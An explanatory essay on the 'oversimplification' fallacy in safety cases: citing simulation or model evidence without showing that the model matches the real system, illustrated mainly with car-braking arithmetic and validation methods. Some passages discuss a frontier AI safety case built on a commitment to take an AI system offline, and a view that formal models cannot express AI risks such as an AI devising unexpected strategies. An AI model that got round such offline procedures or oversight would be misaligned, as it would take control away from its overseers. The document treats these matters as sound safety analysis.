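# Oversimplified models as support for safety claims: showing that a model corresponds to the real system

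## Safety claims that rest on a model

Engineers often support a claim that a system is safe with evidence from a model, such as a simulation, a set of equations or a laboratory rig, rather than from the system itself. Suppose a car maker claims that its automatic emergency braking will stop the car before it hits a stationary vehicle, from any speed between 10 and 50 km/h. Its evidence is a computer simulation in which the car approaches an obstacle several thousand times and stops before hitting it every time. This result is evidence about the physical car only if the simulated sensors, brakes and road behave like the real ones in the ways that determine where the car stops, and the car maker has to show that they do.

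Since January 2026 Euro NCAP, the organisation behind the star ratings for new cars in Europe, has let manufacturers predict some of their crash-avoidance results by simulation. Under the rules in its *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), a manufacturer may assume "perfect perception", which roughly means that the simulated sensors detect every object in their field of view with certainty. It may also simplify the way the car moves, as long as the simulation keeps the characteristics that matter in the scenario. Euro NCAP then picks test cases at random, runs them on a track with a physical car, and compares the results with the simulation. If too many of these comparisons fail, it rejects the simulation results for the whole group of scenarios.

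A claim like the car maker's usually appears in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Some industries require one. Graydon notes in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that UK military contractors must maintain a safety case for the whole life of a contract. The claims are the statements a regulator or buyer has to accept ("the car stops in time"), the evidence is the test results, analyses and records, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claims. The target system is the system the claims are about, here the car on the road.

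A model is anything that engineers study in place of the target system. A simulation imitates the system's behaviour step by step on a computer. An abstract model describes the system in equations or logic, from which people calculate results or prove theorems. A test rig is a physical model, such as a brake assembly on a bench or a car at one-tenth scale. Hybrids are common, such as "hardware-in-the-loop" testing, in which a car's real control computer receives simulated sensor signals. An artificial setting in which testers observe an AI system is also a model, because the safety claim is about how the system behaves in ordinary use.

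People mostly have good reasons for using models. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), testers would have to drive a self-driving car hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that it kills no more people than human drivers do. A software update may then require new evidence, and the driving exposes other road users to the failures the testers hope to find. A simulation can repeat a rare or dangerous situation as often as needed, cheaply and on many machines at once. Sometimes the target system does not exist yet, so researchers can only study a model.

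A poor model can mislead engineers in two ways, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence and false alarms. False confidence arises when the simulated world is easier than the real one, so failures stay hidden. False alarms arise when the simulation is harder than reality or unrealistic in some other way, and engineers spend time investigating faults that exist only in the simulator. False confidence is more dangerous because it can put an unsafe system on the road with a safety case that supports it.

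### The oversimplification fallacy

The name "oversimplification" for this error comes from *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, a 2006 conference paper by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues. The paper applies it to arguments that cite evidence from models of a system's behaviour "but fail to show that the models correspond to the system in question". Such arguments lack support for a correspondence claim, which is the claim that the model matches the target system closely enough, in the relevant respects and conditions, for a result from the model to apply to the system.

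They classify oversimplification under "omission of key evidence", a category for arguments that would be complete if they included something necessary that is missing. The category also includes fallacious composition, the inference that a system is safe because each part is, without considering how the parts interact. Fallacies in the same category need similar repairs, and in this one the repair is to add evidence. A reviewer who finds oversimplification can therefore keep the simulation results and ask for the comparison with the real system, whereas an irrelevant premise should be removed.

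Greenwell and colleagues had studied failed systems, including a minimum-altitude warning system whose failure contributed to a major airline accident, and suspected that bad reasoning was common in safety arguments. They searched for publicly available safety arguments and found eight, from fields including air traffic management, rail and nuclear engineering. They chose three that non-experts could follow. The first supported a plan by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. The second concerned a Swiss repository for radioactive waste in a rock formation called the Opalinus Clay. The third was a preliminary Eurocontrol study of a single safety case for its members' entire airspace. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked the reasoning they thought faulty, and then compared notes.

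| Safety argument | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Total, counting shared finds once | Most frequent fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | Using the wrong reasons (16) |
| Opalinus Clay | 3 | 0 | 2 | Omission of key evidence (2) |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | Fallacious use of language (6) |

(One of reviewer A's three finds in the Opalinus Clay argument turned out, on discussion, to be sound reasoning.)

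A typical "wrong reason" came from the vertical separation case. Four premises supported the claim that there was direct evidence for the validity of the flight crews' training design. Only one concerned validity; the other three stated that various parts of the training programme had been specified.

Going by the totals, both reviewers flagged only 8 of the 45 fallacies. This is partly because reviewer A stopped marking one repeated inference after the first few instances, while reviewer B marked them all. But the reviewers also noticed different problems. In one argument, each found two cases of ambiguous or misleading language, with no overlap. Graydon points out that perfect agreement is too much to expect, since a single bad step can fit the definition of more than one fallacy. Still, a safety case that has satisfied one careful reader may well contain faults that another would catch.

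After the reviews, Greenwell and colleagues merged five general catalogues of fallacies, dropped those they thought unlikely in a safety argument (emotional appeals, deliberate deception, errors of formal logic) and arrived at 33 fallacies in eight categories, including oversimplification. However, the published tallies use the labels of an older textbook and do not count oversimplification separately, so the study does not show how common it is. Five of the 45 instances found fall under omission of key evidence, and some of those might be oversimplification. One criticism of the Opalinus Clay argument comes close. It is that the argument contains no evidence for its claim about how a model relates to the world, namely that the risk assessment treats uncertainties pessimistically, so reality should turn out better than the calculations.

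No later work has obviously filled this gap. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. It takes over much of the 2006 work, but its table of logical fallacies has no entry for oversimplification. The same fault appears under other headings. Its example of a faulty analogy is the inference that a quadrotor drone will complete a mission because a fixed-wing drone did, when nobody has shown that the differences between the two are irrelevant. The same inference from a simulated drone, instead of a fixed-wing one, would be oversimplification.

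There is some indirect evidence for automated driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Of these, 94% report a procedure for measuring the difference or checking a remedy, but only 61 studies use more than one family of measures (sensor correspondence, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). Ordinary practice is probably worse, because these are research papers rather than safety cases, and people who study the problem presumably take more care over it than most.

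### What a model may leave out

The name "oversimplification" is slightly unfortunate because it suggests that simple models are at fault, while the definition allows them. A car maker could represent its car as a single sliding block without committing the fallacy, provided track tests showed that the block's stopping distances agreed with the car's to within half a metre. A car maker that simulated every raindrop would still commit the fallacy if it never compared the simulation with a real car.

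Every model leaves things out, and some of the omissions help. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for representations that are not literally true and are useful partly for that reason, because the distortion brings out what matters. A railway map that showed every bend accurately would be harder to use. Bloomfield applies the idea to the materials of a safety case, such as hazard analyses, operational scenarios and risk models, all of which select and simplify. They need to be "true enough" for the purpose at hand.

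The idea of a felicitous falsehood could easily become an excuse, so Bloomfield adds a condition. A coherent account must still be tied to the world by samples that have the features they represent. Elgin's example is a fabric swatch in a catalogue, which has the colour and texture it represents. The swatch is good evidence about the colour of the curtains but poor evidence about whether they will fit the window. Bloomfield allows that simulation results can serve as samples if they have the features for which they are cited. The correspondence claim should therefore demonstrate that the falsehood is felicitous.

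The philosopher of science Wendy Parker developed a related view called "adequacy for purpose". On this view, a model should be judged by whether it is good enough for a particular purpose, since it makes little sense to ask whether it is good in general. Its adequacy depends on who uses it, how, and in what circumstances, as well as on how closely it resembles its target. A braking simulation might be adequate for choosing between two brake-control settings, because an error common to both cancels out, but inadequate for predicting where the car will stop.

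The University of York's *Using simulation*, a guide for engineers who assure robots and autonomous systems, also asks for a demonstrated correspondence between simulation and reality. It adds that how much correspondence is enough depends on what is being modelled and why. In its example, a simulation for testing a vehicle's sensing has to reproduce raw sensor data and the effects of the environment in detail, but doesn't need a detailed model of how the vehicle moves. Euro NCAP's braking simulation has nearly the opposite needs. It may idealise the sensing but must keep the relevant vehicle dynamics, so neither simulation would suit the other's purpose.

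### Verification, validation and partial confirmation

Engineers check a model in two ways. Verification checks that the model or program was built as specified and computes what it is meant to compute. Validation checks its results against the real system for an intended use.

A model can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the car maker's program uses the textbook formula for braking distance, $d = v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is the speed, $\mu$ the friction between tyres and road, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h on a dry road with $\mu = 0.8$, the formula gives 12.3 metres. According to the specification, the sensors detect the obstacle at 15 metres and the brakes act at once, so the simulated car stops with 2.7 metres to spare. The output matches the programmers' hand calculation, so verification is complete and correct.

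On the track, the real camera and its software take half a second longer to detect the obstacle. The car covers 6.9 metres in that time, starts to brake with 8.1 metres left, and hits the obstacle at about 29 km/h. The specification is wrong about the car, and finding that out takes a measurement on the car. Further verification would not have found the error, because the program has no bug. Even when software has been mathematically proved correct, as Bloomfield observes, one still has to know whether the models behind the proof apply.

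Safety documents don't all use "verification" and "validation" in the same way, so a reader has to check what was compared with what. Euro NCAP, for instance, calls its track tests "physical verification testing", but they compare a simulation with a real car, so they are validation in the sense above.

Some critics think that "validation", however it is defined, overstates what modellers can show. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can establish the truth of a numerical model of a natural system. (They used "verification" for establishing truth, a third meaning of the word.) Natural systems are open, meaning that the modeller never knows all the inputs and has to fill the gaps with assumptions. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel, so it is a logical error to conclude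 that a model is right because its predictions match observation. A match does provide confirmation, which comes in degrees and is always partial.

The argument seems correct, but most of it does not undermine a safety case. The car maker only needs to show that the model's stopping distances are close enough for these manoeuvres on these roads. That is a much weaker claim than saying the model is true, and track tests can support it to a useful degree. The remaining problem is that different models can produce the same output, so two simulations can match every track test so far and still give different results for an untested case.

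Someone can usually test a car in the case a model describes, or in one close to it. No such test was possible for the Opalinus Clay argument, which claimed that the rock would keep a repository that did not yet exist within its safety requirements for at least ten million years. Models of that rock can match every measurement taken so far and still give different predictions for the far future, so it matters that the argument called its treatment of uncertainty pessimistic without showing that it was.

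## What an argument from model to system must show

Written out in full, an argument that carries a result from a model to a real system has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model has property P under conditions D.
2. The model corresponds to the target system with respect to P under conditions D.
3. Therefore, the target system has property P under conditions D.

The oversimplification fallacy leaves out the correspondence claim and infers a claim about the system directly from a claim about the model. This inference is invalid because the claim about the model can be true while the claim about the system is false, as with the braking program with the wrong detection time. More simulation runs would not have helped in that case, because they only support the claim about the model, which was already true.

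Adding the premise "the model corresponds to the system" is enough to make the argument valid, but a regulator should believe the conclusion only if evidence from outside the model supports that premise.

In practice, the property shown for the model usually differs a little from the one claimed for the system. If a car maker wants to show that its car stops within 42 metres, it will want the simulated car to stop within, say, 36. The stricter limit leaves room for the model's errors.

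### The substitution step

Safety engineers have a standard way of arguing from a model to the real system. In the Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) notation, developed at the London consultancy Adelard, a safety case is a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derives a small set of standard steps from an analysis of real cases. One is substitution, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) defines as transforming a claim about an object into a claim about an equivalent object.

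*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) lists several uses of substitution. US regulators can clear a medical device because it is "substantially equivalent" to another device. A manufacturer can argue that a claim remains true after an upgrade. An engineer can argue that a property of a model also holds for the real system because the two are equivalent enough for the purpose.

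The grounds go into a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the replacement is legitimate. Side-claims are especially prominent in Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of the CAE method that Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed partly to stop doubts from hiding in loosely worded steps. If S is the claim about the model, C the claim about the system and W the side-claim, the step has the form

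$$W \Rightarrow (S \Rightarrow C), \quad \text{which is equivalent to} \quad (W \wedge S) \Rightarrow C.$$

So the side-claim is a premise, as necessary as the simulation results, and it needs its own evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* acknowledges that people who sketch safety cases often leave side-claims out to save space, but adds that a real application would have to state and justify them. When the evidence comes from a simulation, the omitted side-claim is the correspondence claim, so a reader can't tell whether the writers can justify it or never considered it.

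Assurance 2.0 also separates a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful", and requires a justification for moving between them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, illustrate this with a problem from the Second World War. To decide where to armour its aircraft, the US Army Air Force counted the bullet holes in planes that came back. It found 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These planes were a poor sample of all the planes that flew, since their holes showed where a plane could be hit and still return. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were no holes, rather than on the fuselage.

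*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. Its example is part of an "inability argument", which is meant to show that an AI system cannot cause some harm, here through new kinds of cyberattack. Nobody can test a system on attacks that haven't been thought of, so the argument relies on limiting the damage. The developer commits to detecting a new type of attack within one day, revising the safety case within the next five, and taking the system offline within one more. It must also show that an AI-enabled attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in those seven days.

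Barrett and colleagues give an example with details made up for illustration, and they do not present the argument as strong. It starts from the historical claim that no new type of attack has caused losses above $1 billion within seven days of its detection. A substitution step replaces this with the claim that no AI-enabled attack will do so either, and a side-claim cites a separate theory meant to justify the replacement. The model is the historical record, and the target is a kind of attack that is worrying mainly because it may be unlike anything in that record. People choose a substitute because it is easier to assess, which is no reason to think it equivalent, so the argument depends heavily on the side-claim.

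### The parts of the correspondence claim

"The model corresponds to the system" is too coarse a claim to test directly. It contains at least six narrower ones, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

- The model represents the mechanisms on which P depends.
- Its code is correct.
- Its output is accurate enough for the margin claimed.
- The conditions of use lie within its domain of validity, the range of conditions in which someone has shown it to be accurate enough.
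- The system that people build and operate is the one that the engineers modelled.
- All of this stays true after changes.

Suppose a car maker claims that its car stops from 80 km/h within 42 metres on a dry, level road, counting from the moment the control computer orders full braking. In the simulation, brake pressure takes 0.2 seconds to build up, and the car keeps its speed of 22.2 m/s during that time. It then brakes with a friction coefficient of 0.8:

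$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} \approx 4.4 + 31.5 = 35.9 \text{ metres}$$

This leaves a margin of 6.1 metres.

The simulation omits brake temperature, although real brakes lose force when hot. If a long descent reduces the car's deceleration by a fifth, the braking phase grows to 39.3 metres and the total to 43.8, so the claim is false for a driver who has to stop at the bottom of a mountain pass. The simulation would still give 35.9 metres. The car maker can add brake heating to the model or exclude hot brakes from the claim.

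Coding errors can be less visible. Suppose the program updates the car's position ten times a second, using the speed at the end of each interval. The car is moving faster than that during the interval, so the program underestimates the braking distance by about 1.1 metres. Programmers can find this error without a car by comparing the program's output with the formula. The error alone would not make the claim false, but it would use up almost a fifth of the margin without anyone knowing.

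How accurate the output must be depends on the claim. If the real car never needs more than *e* metres beyond what the simulation predicts, it stops within 35.9 + *e* metres, and the claim holds as long as *e* is at most 6.1. A model that can be 3 metres too optimistic is good enough for a claim of 42 metres, but would not support a claim of 38. (Estimating *e* takes measurements on the real car.)

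The argument must also show that the model holds in the conditions the claim covers. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the same formula gives 54.8 metres. This doesn't refute the claim, which is about dry roads. But the claim also covers dry roads at minus ten degrees and dry roads covered in loose gravel. Unless the car maker has checked the model in those conditions, it has to narrow the claim.

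The remaining two parts can fail even when nothing is wrong with the model. If owners drive on worn tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.65, the car needs 43.2 metres to stop. The simulation may be an excellent model of the car that left the factory, but the safety claim is about the car on the road. If a software update makes the brakes engage more gently, so that pressure takes 0.5 seconds to build up, the stopping distance rises to 42.6 metres. The claim is then false, although the brake hardware and the simulation haven't changed. The people who built the simulation may never hear about the update, so someone else must be responsible for checking whether the old results still apply.

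Evidence about an earlier version can be worth surprisingly little. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether a program's output is right. Testers had checked the oracle extensively against the previous version of a system, and the requirements had since changed "a little". To weigh such evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby compare *p*, the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, with *q*, the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, using a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim:

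$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

The oracle would have passed its old checks whether or not it handles the changed requirements correctly. Passing is equally probable in both cases, so the measure is zero and the evidence has no value without further information about what changed. The same comparison is useful for track tests. A car would match the simulation in a single stop with cold brakes whether or not its brakes fade when they get hot, so a hundred such stops provide almost no evidence about how it would brake on a mountain pass.

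### Models that cannot express the problem

Some models can be ruled out as support for an argument without measuring anything. The AI researcher Vojtech Kovarik has proposed a test for this, which is that a model cannot be used to evaluate an argument if the argument depends on a dynamic the model cannot express.

In his illustration, Alice has built a rocket that cannot steer after launch, and she points it at the Moon. Bob objects that it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket reaches the place where the Moon was at launch. A model for checking this objection must represent the rocket's direction, a Moon that can move, and how long the rocket and the Moon each take to travel. A model with a stationary Moon is inadequate, however precisely it computes the rocket's path. A flat drawing with a moving Moon and no gravity may be adequate, although it is much less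 realistic in other ways.

Kovarik's test can rule a model out but cannot show that a model is good enough. He points out that a model could meet all of the test's requirements and still be uninformative, because whether the rocket hits the Moon also depends on the Moon's size.

The test suits safety cases well because a hazard, like Bob's argument, gives a reason why the system will fail. The car maker can check whether its simulation includes the factors that each hazard on its list depends on. For example, "The car will not stop in time because its brakes are hot" depends on brake temperature. If the simulation leaves out brake temperature, even a million successful runs cannot be used to answer that objection.

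Kovarik applies the test to his own field and concludes that basically all the formal models considered in AI so far are uninformative about AI risk. The arguments for that risk rely on dynamics such as the difficulty of writing down human preferences, the possibility that an AI finds strategies people would not think of, and the tendency of large disruptions to the environment to harm humans. He knows of no formal model that contains them.

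He limits the test to "straightforward evaluation", in which someone models the dynamics the argument describes, enters the data and looks at the result. He notes that simpler models might be enough for a cleverer approach, such as checking parts of the argument separately. The list of required properties also changes with the wording of the argument, and he has no general procedure for finding a sufficient model. He is confident of the underlying idea but not of his formulation.

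The general test seems right to me, but only as a necessary condition. It is hard to dispute, but people can easily forget to apply it.

The conclusion about AI is more open to challenge, because Kovarik does not go through the models one by one, and a formal model that did contain these dynamics would be an exception. If he is right, a model in which an AI cannot invent an unexpected strategy offers no evidence about whether a real AI will invent one.

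### Finding a fault and ruling faults out

A model needs much less support when engineers use it to look for faults. Suppose the simulated car fails to stop in one run out of several thousand, on a particular bend with a particular load. The engineers can test the real car on a similar bend. If it fails too, they have found a real fault, and it no longer matters how good the simulation was. If it stops, they have spent an afternoon checking a false alarm.

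One example is enough to show that the car fails in some case in D, but the claim that it never fails in D covers every case, so the correspondence claim has to hold across all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby make a related point about "countercases", in which a separate team argues that a system is unsafe. The team needs only one strong objection, much as an attacker needs only one vulnerability while the defender has to cover them all. The asymmetry weakens when the engineers cannot safely repeat a failure on the real system, because inferring a real fault from one found in the model then also depends on correspondence.

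Testing the real system does not remove the need to show that the model corresponds to it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for *n* hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failure is only about 50%. Aircraft regulations require a rate of catastrophic failures no higher than about one in a billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Engineers therefore start with strong confidence, from design analysis and other evidence, that the system has few or no critical faults. With that confidence, *n* hours without failure can support a prediction for about 10*n* hours. But much of the analysis is done on models, so the starting confidence depends partly on how well those models correspond to the real system.

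### Defeaters and the arithmetic of doubt

A reviewer can challenge a correspondence claim in different ways, and the repair depends on the kind of challenge. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For the braking simulation, it could be a track test in which the car took 44 metres to stop under conditions where the simulation predicted 36. The car maker would then have to change the model, the car or the claim.

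An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. For example, the testers may have measured distances with a badly calibrated instrument, or reported only the best ten of fifteen runs. The simulation may be fine, but someone has to repeat the tests.

With an undercutting defeater, the evidence is sound but does not support the claim. Suppose the engineers adjusted the friction coefficient until the simulation matched twenty track runs, then cited the same runs as proof that it matches the car. The measurements are accurate, but the simulation agrees with them because the engineers adjusted it to. If the simulation also matched new runs, that would answer the objection. Oversimplification is also an undercutting defeater, but it undercuts the safety claim rather than the claim that the simulation matches the car. The simulation results may be sound, but nobody has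 shown that they apply to the car.

The same defeater can rebut one claim and undercut another. In the AI example, the developer has successfully tested its emergency procedure for taking the system offline, and a side-claim states that the test was representative of real conditions. Barrett and colleagues' defeater for this side-claim is evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure. This evidence rebuts the side-claim. It undercuts the claim that the system will go offline within a day, because the test still succeeded but is now only weak evidence for that claim.

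Even when each part of an argument looks solid, the remaining doubts add up. The AI argument about the seven-day limit has seven components, counting evidence and side-claims. If they are independent and each has a probability of 99.3%, the probability that all of them hold is

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.952.$$

To be 95% confident in this small fragment, one has to be about 99.3% confident in every component. Barrett and colleagues first tried more ordinary figures, including 60%, 80% and 90% for the three main pieces of evidence, and got a result of about 20%.

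A more cautious method adds up the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.7% total 4.9%, which leaves at least 95.1%. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only multiplication requires it. Subtracting the total doubt from 100% gives a lower bound however the components are related. The whole cannot be more probable than its least probable component, so the true figure lies between 95.1% and 99.3%. For the six parts of the car maker's correspondence claim, at 95% each, the range is 70% to 95%, and multiplication gives 74%. The true figure depends on whether the parts tend to fail together, as they might if one team did all the work with one set of track data.

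It is hard to know where a figure like 99.3% could come from. As an experiment, Barrett and colleagues asked 50 simulated experts, all instances of the small language model GPT-4o-mini, how likely it was that various objections to the AI safety case would be upheld. For seven of the eight objections, the answers averaged between 62% and 73%. These numbers deserve little weight, because nobody had yet tried to address the objections and the experts were one model in different roles, but they are far above doubts of 0.7%.

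Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. By making small changes to the inventors' own examples, they showed that every method could produce implausible results. They also found that the inventors mostly illustrated their methods with examples and rarely tested them by experiment or against historical cases. Practitioners seem sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively.

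Bloomfield and Rushby reply that those methods tried to do two jobs at once, judging whether an argument is sound and how much confidence it deserves. Probability is badly suited to judging soundness, so Assurance 2.0 has people check the logic first and calculates confidence only for arguments that pass. This diagnosis is reasonable but so far untested, since Bloomfield and Rushby say they still intend to try their method on Graydon and Holloway's examples. The method also leaves the input numbers as uncertain as before. Bloomfield and Rushby see the calculations as mainly useful for comparing arguments and deciding where to direct effort, and *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls these methods "fairly weak".

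Every added claim also lowers the calculated confidence, so a car maker that lists six parts of its correspondence claim gets a lower number than one that writes "the simulation is valid" and puts 95% next to it. The same doubts exist in both cases, but the single line doesn't show them, so it should worry a reviewer more.

### Separate arguments for simulations

Including all six parts, with evidence for each, would overwhelm a safety case that also has to cover everything else about a car. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend developing such material separately, so that specialists can review it and other safety cases can reuse it. The main argument then refers to it and shows that it applies.

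Rushby reproduces an example from a public case study of a shutdown system. Its top claim is that doubts about the assumptions behind statistical testing are very small. Separate claims below it address the equivalence of the system under test to the real one, the test environment, and how realistic the test cases are. They even cover whether the frequency of the tests affects the result and whether the tool that judges the outcomes could fail unnoticed. Another claim, which has no counterpart among the six parts above, is that the interaction of the assumptions has been taken into account. This matters because individually harmless approximations may cause problems in combination.

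Engineers use models to assess safety, and safety cases often cite these models as important evidence, but engineers have too little guidance on how to evaluate them. *Establishing Confidence in Safety Assessment Evidence* (Sun, 2012) presents argument patterns for justifying the claim that a model is adequate, and a method for finding inconsistencies between models of the same system. Comparing models is useful when measurements are scarce, although two models that agree may share a mistake.

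Scientists have borrowed the idea for simulations unrelated to product certification. In the CoSMoS project, York and several other universities developed a process for simulating complex systems, such as parts of the immune system. Participants kept the description of the biology (the "domain model") separate from the program's specification (the "platform model"), and used safety-case notation to argue that a simulation was fit for its scientific purpose. The separation guards against writing the pattern under study into the program. If biologists want to know whether a large-scale pattern arises from the behaviour of individual cells, a program that already contains the pattern will reproduce it whether or not their explanation is right.

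In 2020 Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, several of them safety engineers at York, proposed assurance cases for the epidemiological models that governments were using to decide on Covid-19 restrictions. An assurance case is a safety case generalised to other properties, in this case whether a model is fit to inform a decision. Much of the public criticism of the best-known British model, from Imperial College London, had been about its code quality. That criticism was fair, but even correct code would not have established that the model represented how people change their behaviour in an epidemic, or that its assumptions about the virus were close enough for the decision at hand.

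## Measuring the error of a model against the real system

A car maker that relies on a braking simulation needs to know how much the real car's stopping distance can exceed the simulated one. Engineers estimate this in a validation experiment, which Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, define as an experiment whose main purpose is to assess how well a model predicts. According to prostep ivip's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), a white paper by Bosch, ZF and UNITY, clear criteria for trusting simulation results are often missing. Many decision-makers therefore still rely on physical tests, even when they have meaningful simulation results.

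### Setting up the comparison

The engineers start from the safety claim and pick the quantity it depends on. If the claim is that the car stops within 42 metres from 80 km/h on a dry, level road, that quantity is the distance the car travels after its control computer orders full braking. Average deceleration would be a poor choice, since a simulation can match it and still have the wrong delay before the car starts to slow. Roy and Oberkampf recommend measuring more detailed quantities as well, which here could include brake pressure and wheel speed. If the simulated pressure rises too fast and the simulated tyres grip too little, the two errors may cancel out in the total distance, and only the detailed measurements would reveal them.

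The real car and the simulated one must then brake under the same conditions, so the testers record the speed, track friction, slope and load, and the modellers enter these values into the simulation. Even small differences in these values can distort the comparison. A car that starts braking at 81 km/h needs about 0.9 metres more to stop than one that starts at 80 km/h, and if nobody recorded the extra speed, the engineers will wrongly attribute the 0.9 metres to an error in the model.

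Roy and Oberkampf also want the comparison to be blind, meaning the testers tell the modellers the test conditions but not the measured result. Modellers who know the result can easily stop looking for mistakes once the simulation agrees with it. The two groups should still design the experiment together and run the simulation beforehand to find out which conditions they need to measure most carefully.

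Suppose the test track has a friction coefficient of 0.75. With a delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes take hold, the simulation predicts a stopping distance of 38.0 metres, but the car takes 40.0 metres to stop.

### Comparison error and validation uncertainty

The model is not necessarily wrong by two metres, because the measurement has errors too. A widely used way of separating the two comes from ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20. (ASME is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.) The standard was written for fluid flow and heat, but the arithmetic works for any single number that one can both simulate and measure. With *S* for the simulated value and *D* for the measured one, the comparison error is

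$$E = S - D = 38.0 - 40.0 = -2.0 \text{ metres.}$$

The organisers of a Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis (2008) published a simplified version of the procedure, which splits *E* into its sources:

$$E = \delta_{model} + \delta_{num} + \delta_{input} - \delta_D$$

The first term, which the engineers want to know, is the error that comes from the model's assumptions about the car. The numerical error $\delta_{num}$ arises because a computer solves the equations approximately, for example in small time steps. The input error $\delta_{input}$ comes from wrong values for inputs such as friction, and $\delta_D$ is the measurement error.

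Nobody knows these last three errors exactly, but engineers can estimate how large each is likely to be. They express this as a standard uncertainty, roughly the standard deviation of the possible error. For the numerical part, they rerun the simulation with smaller and smaller time steps and see how much the answer still changes. For the inputs, they vary each one within its plausible range. An uncertainty of 0.018 in the friction coefficient, for instance, translates into 0.8 metres of stopping distance. For the measurement, they consider the accuracy of their instruments and the scatter between repeated stops. If the three standard uncertainties are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 metres, the validation uncertainty is

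$$u_{val} = \sqrt{u_{num}^2 + u_{input}^2 + u_D^2} = \sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.8^2 + 1.2^2} \approx 1.53 \text{ metres.}$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model error lies within two standard uncertainties of *E* with about 95% confidence:

$$-2.0 \pm 3.05, \quad \text{or from about } -5.1 \text{ to } +1.1 \text{ metres.}$$

A negative error means that the simulated car stops too soon. So the model may be five metres too optimistic or one metre too pessimistic, and we cannot tell which from the test.

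The car maker wants to use the simulation for a similar condition that it has not tested, where the prediction is again 38 metres. The real distance could be as long as 38 + 5.1 = 43.1 metres, which does not support a claim of 42 metres. This assumes that the model error is the same in both conditions and ignores any new numerical and input errors in the second prediction. Only stops that are too long are dangerous, so the car maker might prefer a one-sided 95% limit, at 1.64 standard uncertainties. That limit is 42.5 metres, which is still too long. Adding two metres to every prediction to correct for the observed difference doesn't help, because the corrected prediction is 40 ± 3.05 metres and the upper limit does not change.

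Better measurements might help. If the difference stayed at exactly two metres, the car maker would need a measurement uncertainty of about 0.33 metres to support the claim. It could achieve this by averaging 14 stops, provided the 1.2 metres of uncertainty came entirely from random scatter. Averaging would not remove a constant error, such as that of an instrument that always reads half a metre short.

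The formula for $u_{val}$ also requires the errors to be independent. Suppose the engineers use one friction measurement both as an input to the simulation and to adjust the track results to a standard surface. An error in that measurement shifts *S* and *D* in the same direction and largely cancels out of the comparison, but the formula counts it twice. The full standard gives a more complicated calculation for such cases.

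### Judging the error against the margin

People disagree about whether validation includes judging if the model is accurate enough. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that the V&V 20 procedure estimates the model error and does not give a pass/fail result. The US National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) defines validation as assessing whether the real quantity lies within some tolerance of the prediction, where the intended use determines the tolerance.

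Reporting the two steps separately is useful in a safety case because the estimate can serve more than one claim. The same track test that fails to support a claim of 42 metres would comfortably support one of 45. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (Lin and Dinh, 2020) explains that in nuclear safety analysis, a rough simulation is good enough when a reactor can withstand much higher loads than a scenario would put on it.

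In a teaching example from ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, 2026), a model of a ball launched at 50 metres per second predicts an average range of 86.61 metres, whereas ten real launches average 80.26. The difference of 6.35 metres is slightly smaller than the combined standard uncertainty of about 6.8 metres, so a reader checking only whether the model and experiment were consistent would probably be satisfied. But in the example, the prediction must be accurate to within 7 metres. Adding one combined standard uncertainty to the difference gives an error bound of about 13.1 metres, nearly twice the limit, and adding two gives about 20 metres.

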